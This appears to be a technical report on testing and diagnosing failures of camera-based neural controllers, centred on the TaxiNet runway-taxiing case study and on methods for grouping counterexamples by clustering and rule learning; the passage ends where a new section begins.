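# Diagnosing failures of learned vision-based controllers: grouping counterexamples and testing their causes

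## Camera-based controllers, falsification and what a counterexample is

A vision-based controller chooses steering or motion commands from camera images, using a neural network for some or all of the work. Engineers have built such controllers for cars, drones, robot arms and taxiing aircraft. The network learns from examples, so there is no guarantee that it will work in situations the examples left out. Testers therefore run the finished system many times, usually in a simulator, and search for conditions under which it violates its safety requirement. An automated search can find thousands of failures. Diagnosing them means working out how many different problems there are and what causes each one. To do this, engineers sort the failures into groups, propose a cause for each group, and run the system again with the suspected cause removed.

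### Once round the loop

Take a small vehicle that has to follow a painted line. A tester first chooses the scene parameters, which are the settings of the test environment that have a meaning to people: 3 p.m., a clear sky, a start on the line 450 m from its beginning. The simulator renders the image that the vehicle's camera would record there. From this image the network computes an output, for instance that the vehicle is 0.4 m left of the line. The controller converts the output into a steering angle, the vehicle moves for a fraction of a second, and the simulator renders the next image from the new position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compresses the loop into one line, to which it helps to add a symbol E for the environment:

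next state = f(state, C(P(state, E)))

Here P is the camera, C is the controller including its network, and f is the physics of the vehicle. E is the environment, which *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) defines as everything external to the robot, such as obstacles, weather and time of day. The scene parameters fix E and the starting state.

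The controller operates in a closed loop, so each action changes what the camera sees next, and errors can build up or cancel. If in one frame the network estimates that the vehicle is further left than it is, the vehicle drifts right, and a correct estimate in the next frame brings it back. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network trained to copy human drivers may deviate and then reach situations that are rare in its training data, where its errors compound until the car leaves the route or crashes. *LaWanle* (2026), on why driving models fail at simple turns, gives the same account.

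In a modular system, the network only estimates something, and separate code acts on the estimate. Chakraborty and Bansal tested one in which a network takes images from a camera on an aircraft's wing and estimates two numbers, the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centerline and its heading error. The controller then takes the tangent of a weighted sum of the two (weights −0.74 and −0.44). A tester can read both estimates and compare them with their true values.

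End-to-end systems offer no such obvious place to look. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, for example, is a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a tester typically has to let the robot attempt the whole task and then learns only whether it succeeded. The two kinds of system are less distinct than their names suggest, however. Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many driving systems described that way still build maps and object lists internally. These systems are called end-to-end because their training ties those parts to the final driving.

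### Specification and robustness

A specification is the precise requirement a run must meet. For the vehicle on the line, it could be to stay within 1.5 m of the line for the whole run. Boeing set the same limit for an experimental taxiing aircraft, which Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*.

A bare pass or fail hides the difference between a near miss and a disaster. Testers therefore compute the robustness ρ, a number for how far a run is from violating the specification, with negative values for runs that violate it. Write d(t) for the vehicle's distance from the line at time t. Then

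ρ = minimum over t of (1.5 m − |d(t)|)

The formula combines two rules of signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) states that the robustness of a "value at most limit" requirement is the limit minus the value. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) states that the robustness of an "always" requirement is the lowest robustness reached over the period, and that its sign shows whether the run met the requirement. A run whose largest deviation is 4 m scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, while a run whose largest deviation is 0.6 m scores +0.9.

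Because the formula takes a minimum, a single moment determines the score. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this moment the critical time point and uses it to focus the search for failures. It is also a sensible place to start examining the camera images, although the mistake that led to the deviation will usually be some frames earlier. The drawback is that the score ignores the rest of the run, so a vehicle that swings out to 4 m once and recovers gets the same −2.5 as one that stays there, even though the two failures may well have different causes.

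### Searching for failures

Falsification is the automated search for conditions under which a system violates its specification. It returns a counterexample, which is one run in which the violation happened, together with the conditions of that run. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, by Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, describes the witness of a failure as an environment together with the path the system took through it, so a misread image alone would not count.

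*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a testing toolkit of the same name, gives an example in which a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when the distance was less than 15 m. The toolkit's search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the color of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's cruising speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then began its lane change too late and crashed.

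Testers search over scene parameters such as colors and positions, rather than the pixels the network takes as input, partly because the pixel space is so large. The images in Chakraborty and Bansal's aircraft study were 360 by 200 pixels in three color channels, which makes 216,000 numbers per frame. Most combinations of these numbers are also not pictures of anything, and Chakraborty and Bansal note that not every array of the right shape is a valid real-world image. Elimelech and colleagues add a reason specific to closed loops. What the camera records depends on the vehicle's position, which depends on its earlier actions, so a tester has to generate the sequence of frames by running the simulation and cannot choose it freely. People can also recognize a failure stated in scene parameters. Fremont and colleagues contrast their counterexamples, which could easily arise on a real runway,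 with failures produced by altering individual pixels.

Search methods are passive or active, depending on whether they use earlier results to choose the next test. Among the passive methods, random sampling draws each setting independently, and a Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that covers the range more evenly than random draws do. Among the active methods, the cross-entropy method shifts its sampling distribution, round by round, toward the settings that gave low robustness, and Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of how robustness depends on the settings and uses it to pick the next test. Dreossi and colleagues divide the methods this way, but Elimelech and colleagues class cross-entropy as passive because it never builds a model of the system, so readers need to check how each paper uses the terms. Language models that propose the next test, as in *Large Language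 Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, are a newer kind of guided search.

Guiding the search may not always help. In the experiments of *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), uniform sampling found most of the failing runs. With VLA policies, guidance can help a lot. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) had four policies pick up everyday objects in a simulator, varying the object, its position and its orientation. They trained a second model on earlier outcomes to predict which new scenes would cause failures, while still favoring scenes unlike those already tried. One policy, GR00T-N1.6, had a success rate of 64.4% on scenes chosen by a less targeted method and 34.7% on scenes chosen by theirs. These rates depend on how the scenes were chosen, and neither measures how often the robot would fail in a real kitchen. Corso,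 Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Guided search also distorts the relative sizes of any groups that testers later form from its results.

### The error table

Testers keep the results in an error table, with one run per row, giving its scene parameters and its robustness. For the vehicle on the line, four rows could look like this (the numbers are invented):

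| Run | Time of day | Sky | Start along the line | Largest deviation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | clear | 200 m | 0.6 m | +0.9 |
| 2 | 15:00 | clear | 450 m | 4.0 m | −2.5 |
| 3 | 15:00 | overcast | 300 m | 0.9 m | +0.6 |
| 4 | 16:00 | clear | 700 m | 2.1 m | −0.6 |

Runs 2 and 4 are counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues define the table as containing only counterexamples, while Fremont and colleagues record every run. Recording every run is better for diagnosis, because a tester who sees only failures cannot tell whether clear skies are more common in failures than in other runs. Kanwal and colleagues also record every run of their robot policies, but with a 1 for failure or a 0 for success instead of the robustness.

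A failure mode is a group of counterexamples thought to share one cause. The shared cause is a hypothesis, since runs 2 and 4 may look alike in the table but fail for unrelated reasons.

### When a network error does no harm

The network makes errors in nearly every frame, and most of them never cause the system to fail. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which the same misestimate can be far more catastrophic near a wall than in an empty hallway. Whether an error causes a failure depends on how much space the vehicle has, how fast it is moving, and whether the next few images allow a correction.

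In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each perception error matters for driving. Standard object-detection scores penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. For each error in two sets of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues instead computed how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of an object the network had missed, or how much speed it would lose to an object that was not there. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. Those shares depend on the thresholds chosen, and the researchers say the measure cannot replace closed-loop testing, in which the car replans and can make up for a mistake.

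Comparisons of whole driving systems support the same conclusion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven systems and ranked them in two ways. The first ranking used open-loop error, the distance between the path a system planned and the path a human driver had taken, measured without letting the system drive. The second used the system's score when it drove in simulation. If smaller planning errors reliably meant better driving, the rank correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven systems. An open-loop score that penalized collisions and leaving the road, and rewarded progress, predicted driving performance much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Both samples are very small, but the results suggest that open-loop errors can be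 informative if they are weighted by their consequences.

A large network error in a failing run is only a possible cause of the failure, because larger errors may have done no harm in other runs.

### Three things people call "the cause"

Suppose the vehicle leaves its line on a clear afternoon, and three engineers give different explanations that may all be right. The first blames a factor in the scene, the vehicle's own shadow on the ground. The second points to a feature of the image, a dark diagonal edge in the lower half. The third has found a computation inside the network: a group of units whose activations, the numbers a layer computes for a given input, jump just before the bad estimate.

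Evidence for one kind of explanation, whether a scene factor, an image feature or an internal computation, does not establish the others. An and colleagues moved an irrelevant object around a robot's workspace while keeping the instruction, target object, starting pose and camera view fixed, and found that failures clustered in particular areas. This is good evidence about a factor in the scene, but it does not show which pixels mattered. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports copying activations from one task into a VLA policy, π0.5, while its camera showed a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot repeated the movement of the first task. This links the movement to a computation inside the policy but does not identify anything in the scene that would trigger it. Image features lie between the two and do not match scene factors one to one, since a tire mark could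 produce much the same dark edge as a shadow, and one shadow produces many different edges as the sun moves.

### Root causes, and why the table cannot establish them

In this report, a root cause is a factor whose removal, with all else held fixed, removes most failures in a group. The term has no agreed formal definition. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, find none in the literature for individual cases and observe that most root cause analysis identifies only associations. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) uses a test similar to ours, requiring that repairing the factor restore normal behavior. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the smallest set of obstacles whose removal avoids a car's crash from the smallest set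 that is enough to reproduce the crash, and show that the two can differ. Our definition is of the first kind, applied to a group of runs.

The removal test is looser than the definition Lu and colleagues propose, which also requires that nothing further upstream act through the root cause. Under their definition, the hour of the day would be the root cause, because it determines the shadow. The removal test also accepts the shadow, which an engineer can do more with. However, several links in one causal chain can pass the test, so a diagnosis has to specify which one it refers to.

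An error table is not enough for this test, because it records only what happened together. In the four rows above, both failures came on clear afternoons, and both also started more than 400 m along the line, where there might be a junction or worn paint. More rows would probably separate those two explanations, but they could not separate the shadow from the angle of the sun if the time of day sets both. The table also has no column for the shadow. In the taxiing study, time of day was also a proxy for a shadow. Sometimes the test generator makes columns correlated. Fremont and colleagues allowed rain only with cloud types that can produce it, so any effect of rain would show up partly as an effect of clouds.

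A targeted test avoids this problem by using a set of new runs that change only one suspected cause, to confirm or reject it. For run 2, the tester would turn off shadows in the simulator and keep the hour, sky, brightness and starting point the same. If the robustness rises from −2.5 to above zero, the failure depended on the shadow, and the tester can go on to run 4 and the rest of the group. If it stays near −2.5, removing the shadow is not enough to prevent the failure, and the tester would next check the stretch of line beyond 400 m.

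## A worked case: why a taxiing aircraft left its centerline

Fremont and colleagues, from Boeing and the University of California, tested TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway's centerline. Their study is a clear published example of the whole procedure. They ran thousands of simulated tests, plotted the results, formed hypotheses from the plots and camera images, and tested one of them by experiment.

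The study dates from 2020, and the researchers call TaxiNet a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Boeing had developed it for Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. Boeing (2025) describes later tests on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan that steered itself at a NASA facility with pilots on board, but does not say whether that system draws on TaxiNet. Researchers still use the taxiing problem as a benchmark, and the 2026 paper *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* includes a small version of the network among its test cases.

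### The aircraft and the test

TaxiNet is a modular system with a forward-facing camera on the right wing. Its network uses the camera's images to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its sideways offset from the centerline) and heading error (its angle to the centerline). A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, examined a 24-layer centerline network that Boeing had supplied, possibly a different version from the one in the 2020 tests. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that a TaxiNet network of the same size had average errors of 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees on 11,108 images. The distance error is large relative to the 1.5 m limit, but a tester can't tell from an average how often the aircraft would stray, or where.

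To find that out, Fremont and colleagues ran the whole loop in X-Plane, a flight simulator that rendered the camera images and computed the aircraft's motion. Six scene parameters defined each test:

| Scene parameter | Range in the first search |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Start along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
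| Start to the side | up to 8 m left or right of the centerline |
| Starting angle | up to 30 degrees left or right |

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Boeing's limit of 1.5 m applied throughout, but an aircraft that starts 8 m to the side violates it before it has moved. For such runs Fremont and colleagues used a weaker requirement, that the aircraft come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. In temporal logic, with CTE for the cross-track error, this is

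◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The diamond stands for "at some moment in the first 10 seconds" and the square for "from then on". The robustness of an "at some moment" requirement is the highest value over the period, while "always" takes the lowest, so

ρ = max over t from 0 to 10 s of [ min over t′ from t to 30 s of (1.5 − |CTE(t′)|) ]

The later t is, the fewer moments the inner minimum covers, so it can only stay the same or rise. The maximum is therefore always reached at t = 10 s, and the formula reduces to

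ρ = min over t from 10 to 30 s of (1.5 − |CTE(t)|)

Only the last 20 seconds count. An aircraft that weaves at first but settles by the tenth second passes, while one that follows the line for 25 seconds and then drifts 2 m away fails with a score of −0.5.

The team chose the ranges so that every run began on the runway and close enough to the centerline for the aircraft to reach it in time, which ruled out an impossible start as the cause of any failure.

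Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had been trained on, a rare precaution in this kind of work that kept them from working backward from known gaps in the training data. After drawing their conclusions, the researchers learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated all the experiments. The published numbers come from this second round. The results were qualitatively the same, so the problems described below appeared in two separately trained networks.

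### Almost half the runs failed

The researchers simulated more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them. The remaining runs, roughly 1,800, are counterexamples, and in about a fifth of those (9.1% of all runs) the aircraft left the runway.

No search guided the tests toward failures, but these proportions and the 45% failure rate still depend on the ranges in the table. The program that generated the tests was as likely to choose 6 am as noon and put rain in a third of all runs, and few airports have a climate or timetable like that.

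It also gives no hint of the cause. To find it, the researchers plotted robustness against the parameters in the error table, instead of using the clustering and other automatic analysis methods in their toolkit, VERIFAI.

### Reading the plots

The first plot showed each run as a dot against time of day, with a line for the median of each half hour. Nearly all runs in the late morning passed. In the early morning, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centerline, which the researchers attributed to dim light.

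The cloud data fit the dim-light explanation. At 8 am, performance was much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, as expected if the network needs light. But the early sun is also low, which changes more in an image than its overall brightness. The researchers report no test in which they brightened the early-morning scene and changed nothing else, so dim light remains a plausible but untested explanation.

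The pattern was sharper for distance along the runway. TaxiNet performed about equally well wherever the aircraft started, except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where robustness fell to around −30. At that value, the aircraft is more than 31 m from the centerline at its worst moment. The researchers found on the airport map that another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 m. In the simulated images, the crossing hides both the centerline and the edge markings.

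The table records where each run started, and the aircraft then rolls forward, so the failures begin at starting positions about 100 m before the crossing. Fremont and colleagues do not give the aircraft's speed, but *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a similar X-Plane experiment in which the aircraft taxied at 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft starting at 1,350 m would reach the crossing after 20 seconds, with 10 seconds of the run left in which it could leave the centerline.

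This diagnosis is stronger than the one about dim light, because the map is independent of the test results and the two agree on a short stretch of a 2,000 m range. But it doesn't establish why the network fails at the crossing. The network may have no line to measure from, or it may base its estimate on the other runway's edges and markings instead. A tester could separate these causes by painting the missing centerline back into the simulated scene or by removing the other runway's markings, but the researchers did neither.

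Some runs failed even at good times of day and far from the crossing. The team traced these to other factors, such as a large starting angle or a start far from the centerline. Such starts were hard for TaxiNet, but the aircraft passed every test it had failed when the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values. The team did not list rain among the parameters with a large effect.

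### The clear-afternoon puzzle

At 8 am, stratus clouds made performance much worse than it was under a clear sky, but at 2 pm they made it better. An average over the whole day would have obscured this reversal, which the researchers saw only because they plotted performance by time of day separately for each type of cloud. Under a clear sky, performance also rose and fell sharply from one hour to the next.

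The poor results between 2 and 3 pm were odd, because a clear afternoon gives a bright, sharp picture of the runway. The researchers could rule out excess brightness as the cause without any new runs, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest.

The irregular curve could still have been partly noise. Given the probabilities in the test program, only one run in nine had a clear sky, which left about 20 runs for each half hour. Those runs began at different places, angles and distances from the centerline, so a few more starts near the crossing in one half hour than in the next would move the median.

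The researchers then compared camera images from different times of day. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across the frame during the afternoon. It is much fainter under clouds. If the shadow disturbed the network, it would cause failures on clear afternoons, which is when the unexplained failures occurred. The shadow might also explain the jumps, if its effect depends on its position in the image.

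So far, the only evidence that the shadow was the cause was timing, which the angle of the sun would explain equally well. To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote a test scenario with no clouds and a fixed aircraft position, varying only the time of day. They chose the times with a Halton sequence and ran the scenario twice, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off.

Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were turned off. The sun was in the same place and the sky was equally clear in both sets of runs, so neither can explain the difference. Fixing the aircraft's position also removed noise from the crossing and the awkward starts. Shadows are the study's best-supported explanation for why particular scenes caused trouble, because the researchers tested it by removing the suspected cause.

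The team published the result as a pair of curves and did not count how many of the original clear-afternoon counterexamples would have passed without shadows, which the definition of a root cause used here strictly requires. The switch in X-Plane also turns off every shadow in the scene, although on an open runway the aircraft's own shadow is probably the only one that matters. Finally, the test does not show whether the shadow's dark area, its edge or its overlap with the centerline spoils the estimate.

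The finding about shadows should carry over to other airports better than the pattern in the table would. Where a shadow falls relative to the aircraft depends on the position of the sun and the direction of the runway. On a runway with a different heading, the failures would therefore occur at different hours, and a warning about "clear afternoons" would be wrong.

A follow-up by a partly overlapping team supports the same conclusion. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) ran 500 simulations of TaxiNet and used them to train a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about the conditions, to predict when the system would stray. The tree raised alerts mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This shows only an association, but the method did not depend on anyone noticing a shadow. Early mornings, when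 TaxiNet did very badly in the 2020 study, were not among the main alert times. The follow-up allowed deviations of 2.5 m instead of 1.5 m and may have used a different version of the network, either of which could explain the difference.

### The suspect they dropped

The 2020 tests initially had more than six parameters. The researchers suspected that the black rubber tires leave on runways might interfere with the network's view of the centerline. They wrote an X-Plane add-on that drew a tire mark on the runway, and they varied its position and appearance along with the other parameters. The mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so they removed it from later experiments. They report this in a footnote, without figures.

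This decision was reasonable, but the conclusion holds only for marks like the one they drew. A year later, Torfah and colleagues found that the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (about 300 m) from its start, even when their first decision tree monitored for bad weather and bad times of day. A long band of black skid marks covered the white centerline there, and the network's estimates were wrong. When the researchers added skid marks to the data, the new tree learned to switch to a safe controller after 10 time steps on such a band.

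The two results are compatible. Torfah and colleagues explain that a small patch disturbs the estimates only briefly and the aircraft recovers, while a long one causes a series of errors with no good frames in between. The 2020 test probably lacked a long enough mark. But the later team did not clean the runway and rerun the same tests, so the evidence against long skid marks is the same kind as the evidence about the crossing. Chakraborty and Bansal later tied some taxiing failures to a painted runway marking that the network misread as the centerline.

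### Why plotting was enough

Fremont and colleagues say they could skip the automatic methods because there were so few parameters. Six parameters can be checked one at a time with six plots, and if a failure depends on two settings at once, as the shadow failures did on time and clouds, there are only 15 pairs to check. A test program with 30 parameters has 435 pairs. Splitting the runs by more parameters also leaves fewer in each group. Splitting 4,000 runs by half hour and cloud type had already left about 20 clear-sky runs in each half-hour slot, and dividing those again by starting position would have left most groups with one or two runs or none.

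Even with six parameters, the researchers could use the plots only to choose which runs to examine. They then had to check an airport map and look through the camera images themselves, which a team can do for a handful of patterns but hardly for 1,800 separate counterexamples.

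## Grouping failures by the settings of the scene

A tester with 1,800 counterexamples to sort can let software propose the groups. The easiest data to use are the scene parameters in the error table. A clustering program treats each row as a point, with one dimension per parameter, and groups points that lie close together. The tester then looks for what the members of a group share, such as a late hour or a start near a junction, and treats it as a suspected cause.

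### Clustering the error table

Closeness depends on units. Two runs of the vehicle on the line might differ by 3 hours and 300 m. If the program uses the raw numbers, the starting position decides almost everything, and it would matter far less if the tester had recorded it in kilometers. The usual remedy is to rescale each parameter p to run from 0 to 1:

x = (p − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

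*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to put the positions, speeds, headings and lane numbers of two simulated cars on one scale. Its search discards a new test that differs from an earlier one by less than 1.5% per parameter on average. The formula removes the units, but the result depends on the ranges the tester chose. In the taxiing study, with 12 hours of daylight and 2,000 m of runway, a difference of one hour would count as much as a difference of 167 m, and nothing about the network justifies treating the two as equal.

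Some scene parameters, such as time of day and heading, are circular. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) tested a car detector on scenes with any time of day and any car heading from 0 to 360 degrees. Subtracting clock times puts 23:30 and 00:30 23 hours apart, although they are only one hour apart on the clock. Replacing the hour h with two columns, cos(2πh/24) and sin(2πh/24), places the hours around a circle, so these two times are close together.

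The same scenes had 14 types of weather and 14 car models, neither of which has a natural order. Numbering them 1 to 14 would put some pairs further apart than others for no reason. A tester can instead give each weather type and car model its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if not. Any two weather types, or any two car models, are then √2 apart, which is more than the largest possible difference in a rescaled number. Categories therefore tend to dominate the grouping unless the tester reduces their weight.

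Dreossi and colleagues' toolkit analyzes ordered and unordered parameters separately. It lists the most frequent values of the unordered ones and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the ordered ones, finding the weighted sums of columns along which the rows vary most. If failures all start just before a junction, their starting positions hardly vary, so the first component will pick out parameters that vary freely because they don't matter to the failure. The shared starting position will show up in the components with the *least* variation.

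Clustering has a more basic problem when two causes overlap. Suppose the vehicle on the line fails for two reasons: its shadow confuses the network on clear afternoons, and a junction at 950 m hides the line at any hour. Here are six failures, all under a clear sky (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Time of day | Start along the line | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14:00 | 100 m | shadow |
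| B | 15:00 | 500 m | shadow |
| C | 15:00 | 880 m | shadow |
| D | 07:00 | 900 m | junction |
| E | 11:00 | 920 m | junction |
| F | 15:00 | 910 m | junction |

The tests ran from 06:00 to 18:00, with starts from 0 to 1,000 m. The standard k-means algorithm divides the rows into as many groups as the tester chooses, minimizing the sum of squared distances from each row to the center of its group. With two groups, the best split of the rescaled data puts A and B in one group and C, D, E and F in the other, with a sum of 0.39. The correct split has a larger sum, 0.53, so k-means does not return it. With three groups, k-means puts A with B, D with E, and C with F, and this last group mixes the two causes.

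The algorithm is working as designed, but it is designed to find compact clumps, and the failures form two crossing bands. One band covers all positions in the afternoon, and the other covers all hours near the junction. Runs C and F started at the same hour and 30 m apart, so no grouping by these two settings could separate them. A tester would have to look at what happened during the runs, for instance whether the vehicle left the line before it reached the junction.

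Choosing the number of groups is also a problem, because adding groups always lowers the sum, down to zero when every run has its own group. As an outside reference, Humeniuk and colleagues sorted about 100 failures by hand into seven groups, then adjusted their clustering until it reproduced them. For each of two highway-driving controllers, the adjusted clustering then sorted roughly 200 distinct failures into about 12 groups.

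Humeniuk and colleagues cluster runs by what happened in them and leave out the initial settings. The controllers they test receive positions and speeds directly instead of camera images, but the method would also work for vision-based controllers. They convert each crash into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, then brakes in the same lane", and count how many events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. Two cut-ins at slightly different distances therefore fall in the same group. The groups describe how a crash unfolded, which is often easier to recognize than a range of settings, but one group can still contain crashes with different causes. For example, a shadow and a junction could both produce "drifts left, leaves the line".

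### Rules that separate failures from successes

Clustering uses only the failures, whereas rule learning compares them with the successful runs. A decision tree splits all the runs by the yes-or-no question that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again in the same way. For the vehicle on the line, the first question might be whether the start was beyond 850 m, and the next, for the other runs, whether it was a clear afternoon. The answers along a path to an end point, or leaf, with a high share of failures form a rule.

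This handles crossing bands much better than k-means, but each run still ends in only one leaf. Run C, a shadow failure, would land in the junction leaf. Anchors avoid this restriction because they can overlap. An anchor is a rule built around one example, with just enough conditions that runs meeting them nearly always have the same outcome. Run C could satisfy one anchor for the shadow and another for the junction.

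Kim and colleagues tried both methods on SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in an image. They described four traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language in which a tester specifies the range and probability of each setting. They rendered the sampled scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each situation, they used 950 images to learn rules and another 950 to check them.

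They labeled each image right or wrong by its F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cars the network found, FP the number of false boxes and FN the number of cars it missed. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. An image was labeled right if its F1 score was above 0.8. If an image has one car, a single false box lowers the score to 0.67, which makes the image wrong. If it has four, the network can miss one and still score 0.86, so the image is labeled right despite the missed car. The labels apply to single images, with no vehicle driving, so a wrong image does not necessarily mean a crash.

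The anchor method queries the system many times, which would have been slow if each query had to run the game engine. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the label from the scene's settings, and ran the anchor method on the forest.

They also tried to improve the rules with information from inside the network. They recorded which units in one layer were active for each image and looked for the on/off pattern most closely associated with right or wrong answers. They then split each label in two, for example into "right with the pattern" and "right without it", and learned rules for these finer labels. This improved the rules for successes. In the first situation, the precision of the anchor rule, meaning the share of matching images that the network got right, rose from 72.7% to 89.4%. The rules for failures mostly got worse, probably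 because no single pattern was common among failures; the best one had a support of only 27.6%.

Failure rules did badly on the 950 held-out images as well. They matched so few of the failures, in some cases none, that the usual scores were useless. Kim and colleagues instead wrote each rule back into the Scenic program as a constraint, sampled 500 new scenes from it and counted the errors:

| Situation | Failure rate in the original program | Failure rate under the best rule | Conditions in the rule |
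|---|---|---|---|
| Car jutting across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | car within 8.84 m, of the model Pranger, in one part of the island |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | nearer car within 11.3 m, after 07:30, any weather but "neutral" |
| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | "neutral" weather, before 08:00, limits on one car's heading and another's color |
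| Cars cutting in from two sides | 10.4% | 57.3% | three particular car models, three color ranges |

The new scenes are a fair test of whether the rules predict failures. If a rule had only fitted chance patterns in the first 950 images, the detector would have failed on new scenes matching that rule at about the original rate. The first rule is also surprising enough to be useful, since one would expect a detector to do better when cars are close.

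Closeness may not be the cause. The rule changes distance, car model and place together, and at that spot distance and place are nearly the same setting. A nearer car also looks larger and has a different background. Any of these could be causing the network to fail, and sampling more scenes from the same program would not separate them.

A rule can include conditions that do nothing to separate failures from successes. In the second situation, the best rule for *successes* also requires an hour after 07:30 and any weather but "neutral", just as the rule for failures does, so only the distance separates the two. The game also placed pedestrians near the camera, though the program hadn't specified any, and the network often mistook them for cars. The table had no column for pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchor method did poorly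 in this situation.

A rule can also predict failures well but account for few of them. If the program in the last situation draws each car's model evenly from the 14 available, only one scene in 2,744 has the three models that the rule names, and the color limits reduce that share further. Most failures in that situation must therefore have involved other cars. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87% of the original space of settings, which is hard to reconcile with its conditions.

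### Using rules to guide the search

Kim and colleagues learned their rules after testing, but in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) used decision trees during the search itself. They tested an automatic emergency braking system, in which a sensor locates objects in front of the car, a camera component recognizes pedestrians and a controller brakes. A run counted as a failure if the system recognized the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and the car still hit them at over 30 km/h.

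Each run took 1.2 minutes, and nine settings could vary, including the shape of the road, fog, and the speed and direction of the pedestrian. An evolutionary algorithm produced new runs by combining and altering the most dangerous ones so far. After every few rounds, a decision tree divided all the runs to date, and the search continued only within the leaves where more than half had failed. In one example, 21% of the first 1,200 runs failed. The tree isolated a leaf of 230 runs, 69% of which failed. The runs in this leaf had a curve with a radius of 10 to 40 m and a pedestrian moving at 7.2 km/h or more within a certain range of directions.

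Over 15 repetitions of 24 hours each, the method found 731 distinct failures, while the evolutionary algorithm alone found 411. The failure regions also became more specific, shrinking on average from 17.2% of the input space to 3.5%. The final trees correctly classified 89% of the failures. However, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured this on the same runs they used to build the trees, so the figure shows how well the trees fit those runs, not how well they would classify new ones.

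The researchers showed three regions to three engineers at their partner company on the system, two of whom had no part in the research. The engineers found the curved roads plausible, because a pedestrian on a bend enters the camera's view late and leaves little time to brake. They saw a wider camera or a second one as a possible fix. Earlier trees had not marked curved roads as dangerous. When the researchers looked into this, they found an error in the sensor's output that had caused them to label some collisions as safe. It is therefore also worth investigating why an expected group is missing.

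### Growing a group from one failure

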